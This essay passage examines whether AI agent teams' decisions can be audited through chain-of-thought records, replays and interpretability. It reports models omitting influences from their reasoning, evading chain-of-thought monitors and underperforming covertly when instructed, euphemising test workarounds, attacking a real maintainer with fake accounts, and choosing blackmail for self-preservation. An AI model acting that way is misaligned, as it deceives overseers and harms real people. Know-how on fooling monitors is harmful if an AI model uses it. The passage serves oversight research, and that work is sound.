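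Other sources emphasize the reader. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. The United Nations University essay *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?* (June 2026) applies a similar idea to companies that use AI to monitor their staff. A data scientist, a board member and a regulator can look at the same dashboard and draw very different conclusions, so organizations "may become more visible yet less understandable". The essay gives no data on how often this happens, and the companies it discusses are run by people. But a board that received 300 pages of agents' reasoning would have the same problem.

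### What the reader's tools change

Someone with twenty minutes can read only the agent team's final memo and learn about as much as a reader of the committee's minutes. Length alone is therefore enough to show that the AI organization is *no more* legible than the committee, but not that it is *less* legible. To show that, one would have to show that the extra pages mislead people, say by drawing attention to a striking remark that had no effect.

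The AI organization and the committee are also tied only as long as nobody can use the rest of the transcript. A word search for "café" would find the market agent's news story in seconds, but no search can find a committee member's spoken remark that nobody wrote down. Word search fails when the investigator doesn't know what to look for, or when agents use their own abbreviations.

An *analysis agent*, an AI agent that reads and summarizes other agents' transcripts, can ease the capacity problem because it reads far faster than a person. If it is a copy of the model that wrote the messages, it might also understand their shorthand better. But it can bring back the location problem, because the investigator has to decide whether to believe a summary whose own reasons may lie in the agent's weights. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on such agents and worried about errors they hadn't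 caught.

Defenders of the capacity argument need to show that an investigator with the best available tools learns no more from the transcripts than from a committee's papers and interviews in the same number of hours. A page count isn't enough to show this. Interviews also take time, and the committee's members may have left the bank.

### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree on six questions of fact:

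1. How often does an agent's chain of thought leave out something that changed its decision? If this is common, reading the text carefully won't be enough.
2. Can investigators find the operative reasons some other way, by replaying the decision with a fact changed or by examining the model's activations? If they can, the location argument loses much of its force.
3. How much of a long transcript can people take in with the help of search and analysis agents, and how often do those tools miss or invent something?
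4. When investigators had most of the record of a large group of agents, as they did after the July 2026 break-in, what did they manage to establish?
5. How much does a committee's record leave out, and how well do its members know their own reasons? The worse the answer, the less an AI organization has to do to be more legible.
6. Do people and agents reason differently when they know that someone is recording them? If they do, a complete record may leave out reasons that they would otherwise have stated.

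## Whether the written reasoning is what moved the decision

The lead agent at the second bank wrote a page about the 1.25 rule and mentioned weak demand once. Reading that page more closely won't show whether it explains the refusal, because the reader has nothing to check it against. Researchers address this by planting a hint in the input, confirming that it changes the answer, and then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. This tests *faithfulness*, the degree to which a chain of thought reports the reasons that influenced the answer, because the experimenter already knows that the hint was one of them.

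### The planted hint

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose results Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had to answer. Turpin and colleagues compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, and the feature changed the answers without appearing in any of the reasoning. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples arranged so that the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions and wrote arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the naive picture, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer, because something missing from the text was affecting the answer.

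Those models wrote out their steps only because the prompt asked them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) repeated the test on models trained to think before answering. It used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer key in what looked like the question's metadata, and leaked grading code. It counted only the questions on which a model switched to the hinted option, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two of the better reasoning models of early 2025, acknowledged the hint in their chains of thought 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

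These percentages are less reliable than they look, because another model has to judge whether the text relies on the hint, and two judges can score the same text quite differently. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects to treating every omission as unfaithfulness, because that assumes a model's computation can be set out cleanly as a step-by-step story. A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still report other things accurately. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help anyone investigating the bakery. If the two failed cafés swayed the lead and the text omits them, the reader misses a reason for the decision, whether the text is deceptive or merely incomplete.

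A reader may not suspect that anything is missing from the written reasoning. *Unreliable narrators*, an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, points out that such reasoning often sounds like a tutor explaining how one might solve the problem. The explanation can be a good way to reach the answer even if the model reached it differently.

Hints also test for only one kind of failure. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

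- **Rationalization.** The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it. Planted hints can expose this.
- **Scaffolding.** The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering or deleting written steps and checking whether the answers get worse.
- **Hidden content.** The exact choice of words carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. Rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning should then hurt the model's performance.

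No leading developer publishes results from a set of tests that covers all three, according to Davies and Bearman.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A model can use a hint like "the answer is D" without reasoning about it, so it might leave out only such easy influences and write down the ones that take work. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated reader could almost always tell from the text that the model was using one. A chain of thought that isn't fully faithful can therefore still give an investigator the information he needs.

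In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) asked models to conceal reasoning that the models needed to solve a hard task, and the models mostly failed. Emmons and colleagues argue that the earlier hint experiments found omissions because the models didn't need a chain of thought for those tasks, so it could be a rationalization of an answer the model had already computed.

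This would give auditors a convenient rule, which is to trust the text whenever the case was hard. But Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found cases where the rule fails. One of their tasks was to diagnose thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient, with ten possible diagnoses. They removed one fact at a time, had the model write up to 2,000 chains of thought with the fact and 2,000 without it, and calculated

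R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is how often the model gives the correct diagnosis with the fact present, and p₀ is how often it does so with the fact removed. R is the smallest share of the correct answers that the fact must have influenced.

The same calculation works for a loan. Suppose the lead refuses the bakery in 80 runs out of 100 when the café story is in the file, and in 60 out of 100 when it isn't. R is then 20/80, so the story influenced at least a quarter of the refusals. It should therefore appear as a reason in the chain of thought for at least a quarter of them. If it appears as a reason in only 5%, the score is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2 out of a possible 1.

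To rule out rationalization, Bürger and colleagues kept only the cases that the model almost never got right without a chain of thought (less than 1% of the time). In Qwen3-8B, a small openly published model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either one as a reason. On a second set of medical cases, the model's reasoning also tended to leave out the influence of sex and age.

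Bürger and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment to test whether the model was considering these facts only at the last moment, after writing its reasoning. They took chains of thought written without the fact, found the earliest point at which the model had settled on its answer, inserted the fact there, and made the model answer at once. The patient's sex now had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine entry about 14%. So most of the influence works through the written reasoning. The fact seems to change what the model writes, even though the reasoning doesn't mention it.

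Bürger and colleagues suspect that a consideration will reliably show up in the text only if the model needs many consecutive steps devoted mainly to it. This would reconcile their results with those of Emmons and colleagues, but nobody has tested it yet. If it is right, the text of a committee-style decision is unlikely to be a reliable record of what influenced it. For example, two failed cafés could make every line of a page about the bakery's accounts slightly more pessimistic without the model needing a run of steps about the cafés.

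The experiments were limited to harmless tasks and four models with at most 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. A model could also earn a perfect score by declaring every fact influential. R describes a large batch of runs, so it can't show whether the patient's sex influenced any particular diagnosis. A bakery owner asking about her own refusal would have the same problem.

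### Scoring what a reader can detect

Many developers now measure *monitorability*, a more modest property than faithfulness. It is the degree to which a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect a given property of the model's behaviour, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French while its monitor, the program that reads the reasoning, cannot process French. An incomplete chain of thought can also be monitorable if it includes what the monitor is meant to detect. Oversight therefore needs separate evidence for each property, as *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues.

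OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) describes three kinds of test, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In the first kind, the researchers change the input and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer, as in the hint experiments. In the second, they give the model a problem with only a few known solutions, such as a maths question that requires one of two theorems, and ask the monitor which one the model used. In the third, they ask about a property of the result that they can check themselves. For example, if a model passes every test on an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell.

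The score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of influenced decisions that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of uninfluenced decisions that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the refusals that the café story influenced and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because if the story influenced only two refusals in a hundred, a monitor that never flagged any would be 98% accurate.

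The scoring is lenient when the influence is planted. In one of the paper's examples, a model that picks at random among four options chooses the hinted one 25% of the time. Given the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it chooses that option 85% of the time. By the formula for R, the hint produced 71% of those answers (0.60/0.85), but it actually produced 94% of them (0.80/0.85). A monitor that noticed the hint's influence in only 71% would still get full marks for detection. The researchers are stricter about false alarms. They tell the monitor that the hint was present even in runs where it wasn't, so the monitor has to find signs of the influence in the text.

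Monitors that saw only actions and final answers had middling scores. Those that saw only the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting, even though they couldn't see the tool calls or the answer. Those that saw everything generally did best. This is one of the strongest results in favour of keeping an AI organization's written reasoning, since messages and tool calls alone would be much closer to the record a committee leaves behind.

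Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can nearly match a larger one that thinks briefly, and its reasoning is easier to check, so a bank could choose the smaller model. That choice uses more computing time and gives up a little ability, which they call a *monitorability tax*. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also made monitoring easier. Most of that gain came from what the model wrote to itself while preparing its reply.

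OpenAI reports very low monitorability in one test, called Scruples. Models judged whether someone in a real anecdote had behaved badly, and the prompt sometimes included the user's opinion. Scruples is among the tests that most resemble a situation where a lead agent tells a specialist which way it is leaning.

The published comparison covers models from 2025, including GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's o3 and a few from other companies. Most were fairly monitorable. It isn't obvious how monitorability should change as models grow, because a larger model can do more work inside its activations. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), however, states in its subtitle that larger models follow their written steps more. As the thyroid cases showed, a model can depend heavily on its written steps and still omit what biased them.

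### Thinking and messages outside the text

The results from METR and from Emmons and colleagues both depend on the model having to write in order to think at length. Recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly used in Astra, weakens that requirement because each extra pass through the layers adds sequential steps without adding text.

Take the earlier example of a task with 1,000 dependent steps and a model that can do 50 of them in one pass through its layers. If the model made two passes per token, it would have to write 9 intermediate results instead of 19. With 20 passes per token, it wouldn't have to write any.

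Opaque serial depth measures this directly by counting the steps between readable points. OpenAI's chief scientist put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which is something like the change from 19 to 9. Outsiders can't check the figure, and Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reported design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on companies to publish depths for all near-frontier models, including unreleased prototypes. A third party could verify the numbers by interviewing employees, without seeing the designs.

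Depth is a worse guide to latent communication between agents. As a model reads, it stores activations from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and one agent could pass part of this store to another. Redwood Research warns that this could create a worrying private channel while barely increasing the measured depth, so it also wants companies to disclose whether agents share such stores or keep common memories as activations.

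Latent communication would make an AI organization harder to understand than recurrent depth would. Recurrent depth hides some of what an agent computes before it writes a message, but the message stays readable. With latent communication, an outsider can't even list the reasons one agent gave another.

Redwood Research suggests a further check that doesn't require knowledge of the design. Developers can measure how well a model performs when they don't let it write any reasoning, and compare this with its overall ability. If performance without written reasoning rises much faster than overall ability, the model is probably doing more of its thinking without writing it down.

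### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra showed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute estimated the longest competition maths problems, measured in minutes, that each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. Both organizations also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to obey instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. High controllability is a concern for monitoring because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave things out of it.

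| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controllability, chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the chain of thought caught, after testers told the model to evade detection (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

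The maths figure may be too high because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The wrong answers come from a test in which OpenAI told the models to underperform, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI concludes from such tests that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

The ordinary tests, in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything, matter more for a bank. In Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors that read Astra's chain of thought scored lower than those that read Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap closed.

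The gap didn't close in two of the tests. One involved destructive actions. In the other, the model had to diagnose a patient, and the prompt sometimes included the patient's own opinion. That opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave seemingly independent grounds for them. This is the café problem in a leading 2026 model. Yet Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so an investigator shouldn't assume that private reasoning always discloses more than the finished memo.

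Astra's wording was also less candid than Sol's in places. On impossible programming tasks, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often presented similar workarounds as normal code organization. OpenAI calls this mildly euphemistic and doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment. Committee minutes often use similar euphemisms.

Some results were better. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, although in one environment this was because Astra hid its misconduct more clumsily. When testers asked Astra to secretly do a calculation that was too hard to do without writing, a monitor looking for such calculations always found it. So the limit that Emmons and colleagues described still seems to hold for Astra, but a model can now do much more without writing. Astra wrote less when testers merely told it that a monitor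 was reading.

The UK institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more unclear phrases. The institute didn't test Astra on long tasks with tools, and it made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall. A bank would see only summaries of the reasoning, and on long simulated cybersecurity tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

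### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI thinks Astra is harder to read mainly because it is more capable, not because of its architecture. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and models with more of it also tend to be better at working without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the worrying findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

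Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt called Astra's ability to do hard maths without writing "extremely concerning", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Redwood also worries that once a company uses some recurrence, competition will push it to use more. TNW notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to publish monitorability results and weigh them before releasing a model. OpenAI published its results but released Astra anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputation alone may not be enough to keep models readable.

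OpenAI's defence is only partly convincing. The most dramatic failures did come from tests in which Astra was asked to evade monitoring, but monitorability also fell in the ordinary tests, including the patient-opinion one. If the monitor relied on the chain of thought, the drop in flags is weaker evidence than it looks, because Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating material. OpenAI is also still investigating why monitorability fell. Guan and colleagues found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning in earlier models, so something about Astra or its training was different.

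If OpenAI is right about the architecture, that is not very reassuring, because a company could avoid recurrent depth much more easily than it could avoid building more capable models. If capability alone makes the text less informative, other developers should see the same trend.

There are some milder signs of it. Davies and Bearman audited what the three leading American developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, but still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. After allowing for length, testers found Argon no better at controlling its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic reported that, with the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its chain of thought slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's internal audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its models,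 though the more powerful ones do better. The companies use different tests and mostly run them privately, so nobody can rank the three on this evidence.

### Which of the four questions the text can answer

If the bank keeps the full log and the agents communicate in words, the bank can read what happened and what reasons the agents gave one another, whichever of these models they run on. To read the reasons an agent wrote only to itself, the bank also needs the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI and Anthropic withhold.

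How well the text shows which reasons moved a decision depends on the reason as well as the model. If an agent works through a consideration at length, and couldn't have reached its answer without doing so, the text is good evidence that the consideration mattered. The evidence for this is strongest for the reasoning models of 2025, and Astra's failure to hide long calculations suggests that it still holds for harder problems. A passing mention is much weaker evidence, because models often restate every fact in a case and then use only some of them. If the text doesn't mention a consideration, that is even weaker evidence that it didn't matter. Models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Astra have left out influences that were shown to change their answers, and Astra can handle much harder problems without writing anything.

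The text can't establish what would have changed any of these models' decisions. The experiments that exposed the omissions also relied on changing the input and running the model again. In the bakery's case, the lead could have written the page about the 1.25 rule whether it had applied the rule or had already turned against the loan because of the cafés.

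## Whether reasons can be tested by running the decision again or looking inside the model

The main reply to the location argument is that, even if nobody can read the weights, people can replay a decision with different inputs to learn what the model responds to. The second bank could return the lead agent to the moment before it wrote its page about the 1.25 rule, remove the cafés from the file, and see whether it still refuses.

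Replay works best for reasons that reached the agents as text. If the model learned in training that small food shops often fail, the bank can't remove that information by editing the file. But it can change the bakery to a bookshop in the file and see whether the agents refuse less often.

### How a replay works

1. Restore the instructions, messages and tool results up to a chosen point, with the same model and settings.
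2. Run the agents from there many times with nothing changed. This shows how often they reach the original decision.
3. Change one fact wherever it appears, including in messages that repeat it, and run the agents the same number of times.
4. Compare how often each version leads to a refusal.

Many runs are necessary because models pick their words partly at random, and one different word early on can change the rest of the run. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model broke out of the intended exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Someone who repeated the test once would probably have seen nothing wrong. Fixing the random seed doesn't help much, since it shows only one of the possible runs.

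### The late-payment note

Suppose the bakery's file also contains a note that it made a loan repayment five weeks late in 2024, and that the second bank lets its agents waive the 1.25 minimum for borrowers with a clean record. The bank replays the whole team 200 times, and 184 runs (92%) end in refusal. It then removes the note and runs the team another 200 times, and 70 runs (35%) end in refusal.

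The difference is 57 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. So the note was one of this team's actual reasons, regardless of what was in the final memo. If the bank had run each version only once, it would have had a 37% chance of getting the same verdict both times and concluding that the note made no difference.

The 57 points are not a fixed quantity that belongs to the note. Suppose the bank also edits the accounts so that the bakery could cover its repayments 1.3 times over, and runs both versions again:

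| Income compared with repayments | Refusals with the note | Refusals without the note |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 184 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| 1.3 times | 24 of 200 | 16 of 200 |

For a borrower above the minimum, the note adds only 4 points. It matters mainly because it stops the agents from waiving the rule. Raising the income but keeping the note lowers refusals by 80 points, and removing the note but keeping the income the same lowers them by 57. These reductions add up to more than the 92 points to be explained, so nobody can divide the refusal into a share for the income and a share for the note. Testing only one change would also miss how the income and the note interact.

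The note made the difference in at least 114 of the 184 refusals (62%), according to the formula R from the thyroid experiments. If the original run was typical, the note probably determined its outcome. That might meet a civil court's standard of more likely than not, but as with the thyroid diagnoses, it can't establish whether the note made the difference in any particular case.

### Replaying an attack on a real programmer

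The hacking test mentioned above gave investigators a real decision to replay. In July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The following month, the institute still didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

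UK AISI answered in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a post that accompanies a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was a fictional character, evidence that he was real should have stopped it.

Long agent runs overflow the context window, so the software periodically has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced misleading words like "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They did 25 runs of Mythos 5 at each of nine levels, from no edits to 16. Another program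 simulated the results of the model's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they stopped the run at the same point and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it went on with the task, it continued the attack as often as before, and with all 16 edits it did so in all 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

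So the attack didn't depend on the reason the model had given for it. Someone reading the original transcript would reasonably have concluded that Mythos 5 was mistaken about who was real. The replays suggest that this belief was closer to an excuse, since removing the grounds for it changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. Giving the model a direct order had far more effect than giving it facts.

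The mismatch appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison, which often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch. Preparing for an attack also counted as "continuing the attack." And a model's answer to a question may not reveal a belief it had while working, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interview agents the way an inquiry interviews committee members.

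### A conclusion that replays overturned

In July, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Based on the models' chains of thought, it said they appeared to have believed the targets were simulated. After replaying the incidents, Anthropic wrote in September that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

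Anthropic replayed a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model had written that the company's website was real. When Anthropic inserted a registration record showing that the business was years old, the model accessed the site in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. Anthropic next inserted a banner forbidding access, and the rate fell to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

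Opus 4.7's behavior, then, depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the target was real. The model questioned its permission in only 1.5% of the replays of key moments. Replaying the decision thus made it possible to identify the consideration that best predicted what the model would do, even though that consideration hardly appeared in the transcript. This is good evidence against the strong form of the location argument.

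Another replay shows that a single run can be misleading. An unreleased research model had been breaking into other companies' systems when it recognized a real company's name, declared that company out of bounds and stopped. When Anthropic ran the model again from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the company was replaced with a fictitious one, it never stopped. Recognizing a real company therefore made a difference but usually wasn't enough to stop the model, which a reader couldn't tell from the original transcript alone.

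Replays can also give different answers depending on where the change goes. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases if it was the last thing the model read, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier. In the incident that Anthropic studied, one blunt line stating that a server was on the public internet did stop Mythos 5 from uploading malicious software by its original route, so the model didn't ignore facts in every setting. Another weakness of replays that start partway through a run is that the model may keep misbehaving because it has already begun.

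### Testing one sentence at a time

Researchers can apply the same idea to the chain of thought itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a small reasoning model on ten hard maths problems. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote something else there, and 100 times with the sentence in place. They kept the continuations in which the new sentence meant something different, and compared the final answers using

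importance = Σ q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is how often the model gives answer a with the original sentence, q(a) is how often it does so with a different one, and the sum runs over all the answers. A sentence's importance is 0 if replacing it doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. If the model refused 90% of the time with a sentence from the lead's reasoning and 60% of the time with a different one, the original sentence's importance would be 0.31.

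Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which led to the right answer, 19. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, didn't detect the importance of this step. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with cases where several steps would each have been enough, the same difficulty as with the cafés and the 1.25 rule.

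Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning may not remove the idea, because the model can raise it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They used a scenario in which an AI office assistant learns from e-mails that an executive is having an affair and is about to delete it. Four openly published models sometimes blackmailed the executive, and some of their reasoning included statements that their own survival came first.

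Removing the model's declarations of self-preservation had almost no effect on whether it chose blackmail, although an investigator would probably quote them first. They were also the easiest ideas to remove. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues claim to have shown only that the declarations had little effect, not that self-preservation plays no part inside the model.

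They also found that inserting a human-written sentence into the reasoning usually had little effect, while a sentence with a similar message that the model itself had produced at that point could have a large one. A bank that added "but the late payment was minor" to the lead's reasoning and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the consideration didn't matter.

Resampling can also trace influences that no sentence mentions. Macar and colleagues had a small model decide whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical except for the name. The name is almost never given as a reason in such chains of thought. But across 500 chains of thought for each version, the name changed how often the model made certain points, such as that the applicant was overqualified. On average, these shifts accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names typical of Black women and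 names typical of white men. They call this *nudged reasoning*, in which a hidden influence biases many small steps and no single sentence is false. The thyroid cases fit this description.

### Looking at the activations

*Interpretability* is the study of what a model's weights and activations represent. In principle it answers the location argument more directly than replay does, because it examines the weights and activations themselves, which is where the reasons would be if that argument is right.

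In its September assessment, Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into a paragraph of English. During the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software, the model's text described its surroundings as simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text did, so an investigator with only the transcript would not have had this hint. For example, the model wrote that it was looking at a simulated payment page while the tool described a real one.

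The tool can make things up, though, and Anthropic calls the result weakly suggestive. The tool also sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing out an argument for continuing, so the tool may just have been describing the text. Even an accurate reading would show only that the model had represented something. Researchers would still have to change the activation behind it and see whether the behaviour changed. Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than either interpretability or replays, because researchers have more experience with them. That preference is odd given how its July conclusion turned out, though replays do depend heavily on how they are set up.

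### Why a bank may be unable to replay its own decision

The second bank probably rents its model, so it can't replay the decision once the supplier retires that model. Outsiders may never have had access, since Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A newer model is a poor substitute because it may decide differently. When Anthropic put several models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading its malicious software, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and the newer Opus 5 held back every time.

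The agents' surroundings can also change in a rerun, because the recording contains answers only to the requests they made the first time. If removing the late-payment note leads the accounts agent to look up something new, the bank must either search today's web, which may carry different news, or have another model invent a plausible answer, as Järviniemi and colleagues did.

Invented answers can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it was too aware of being in one. In a larger set of simulated hacking exercises, it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in those exercises, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, so it is unclear whether that suspicion explains the drop in attacks. A loan file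 might look less suspicious than a fake internet, but these studies didn't test that.

The remaining obstacle is cost, which grows quickly with several agents. Each replay of the bakery decision produces about 300 pages of reasoning, so 200 replays produce 60,000 pages. If the file contains 20 considerations, testing the removal of each one with 200 replays takes 4,000 runs of the whole team, and testing every pair takes another 38,000. The bank could save money by keeping the specialists' recorded messages and rerunning only the lead, but the accounts agent's message would still reflect the late payment, so the test would miss most of the note's effect. Resampling every sentence 100 times would cost even more, and Macar and colleagues name cost as their method's main limitation.

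### Why nobody can rerun a committee

The first bank can't return its committee to the state it was in before the meeting. The members would still remember the late payment and the outcome, so if they met again without the note, they would be deciding whether to stand by their first decision. Even a perfect re-enactment would be only one run, and the bank would need many.

An inquiry into a human committee has to use substitutes. It can compare the refusal with the committee's decisions on similar businesses that had always paid on time, if there are enough of them. It can question the members separately, before they have agreed on an account. It can also send matched fictional files to other loan officers, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with CVs, or give the bakery's file without the note to a fresh panel. Apart from the interviews, these methods test how this committee or people like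 its members usually decide, and these five may have had different reasons in this case. Fresh panels are also expensive. Ten panels with the note and ten without would take 100 loan officers, and at the refusal rates in the bakery example the margin of error would still be roughly 34 percentage points either way.

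## Whether anyone can read the record

A replay can only test a reason that somebody already suspects. The second bank had to notice the late-payment note before removing it, and in a larger organization a similar note might be one line among millions.

### The arithmetic of reading and sampling

If an organization had a hundred agents and each wrote a million words a day, together they would produce 100 million words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day gets through 90,000 words, so keeping up would take about 1,100 readers.

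Auditors usually deal with this by sampling, which works well for anything common. Suppose the 100 million words make up a million messages of 100 words each, and 30% of the messages mention weak demand. A random sample of 1,000 messages, which is roughly a day's reading, would estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points.

Sampling works badly for anything rare. If one message in 10,000 holds the key reason, the chance that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one such message is

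1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would need about 30,000 messages, which is 33 days of reading. If only a single message in the whole million holds the reason, a sample of 1,000 has one chance in a thousand of including it.

Reading a random sample of the record may not help, even if the sample includes an important message. Someone who drew the market agent's message that local demand looks weak would see nothing odd about it. The message matters because of the café story in that agent's chain of thought and the lead's later remark about demand, and a random sample is very unlikely to include all three.

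### What lawyers missed in 40,000 documents

Large human archives pose the same problem. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied lawyers who searched a database of about 40,000 documents, or some 350,000 pages, to defend a big corporate lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and paralegals kept revising the searches until the lawyers believed they had that many. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had missed and asked the lawyers which were relevant. On average, the searches had found about 20% of the relevant documents.

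The lawyers had little reason to suspect this, because nearly four in five of the documents they did retrieve were relevant. Their searches failed mostly because people use different words for the same thing. The lawsuit concerned an accident, but people on the defendant's side often called it an event, an incident or a difficulty. A search for "café" would likewise miss what a market agent wrote if it wrote only about weak demand.

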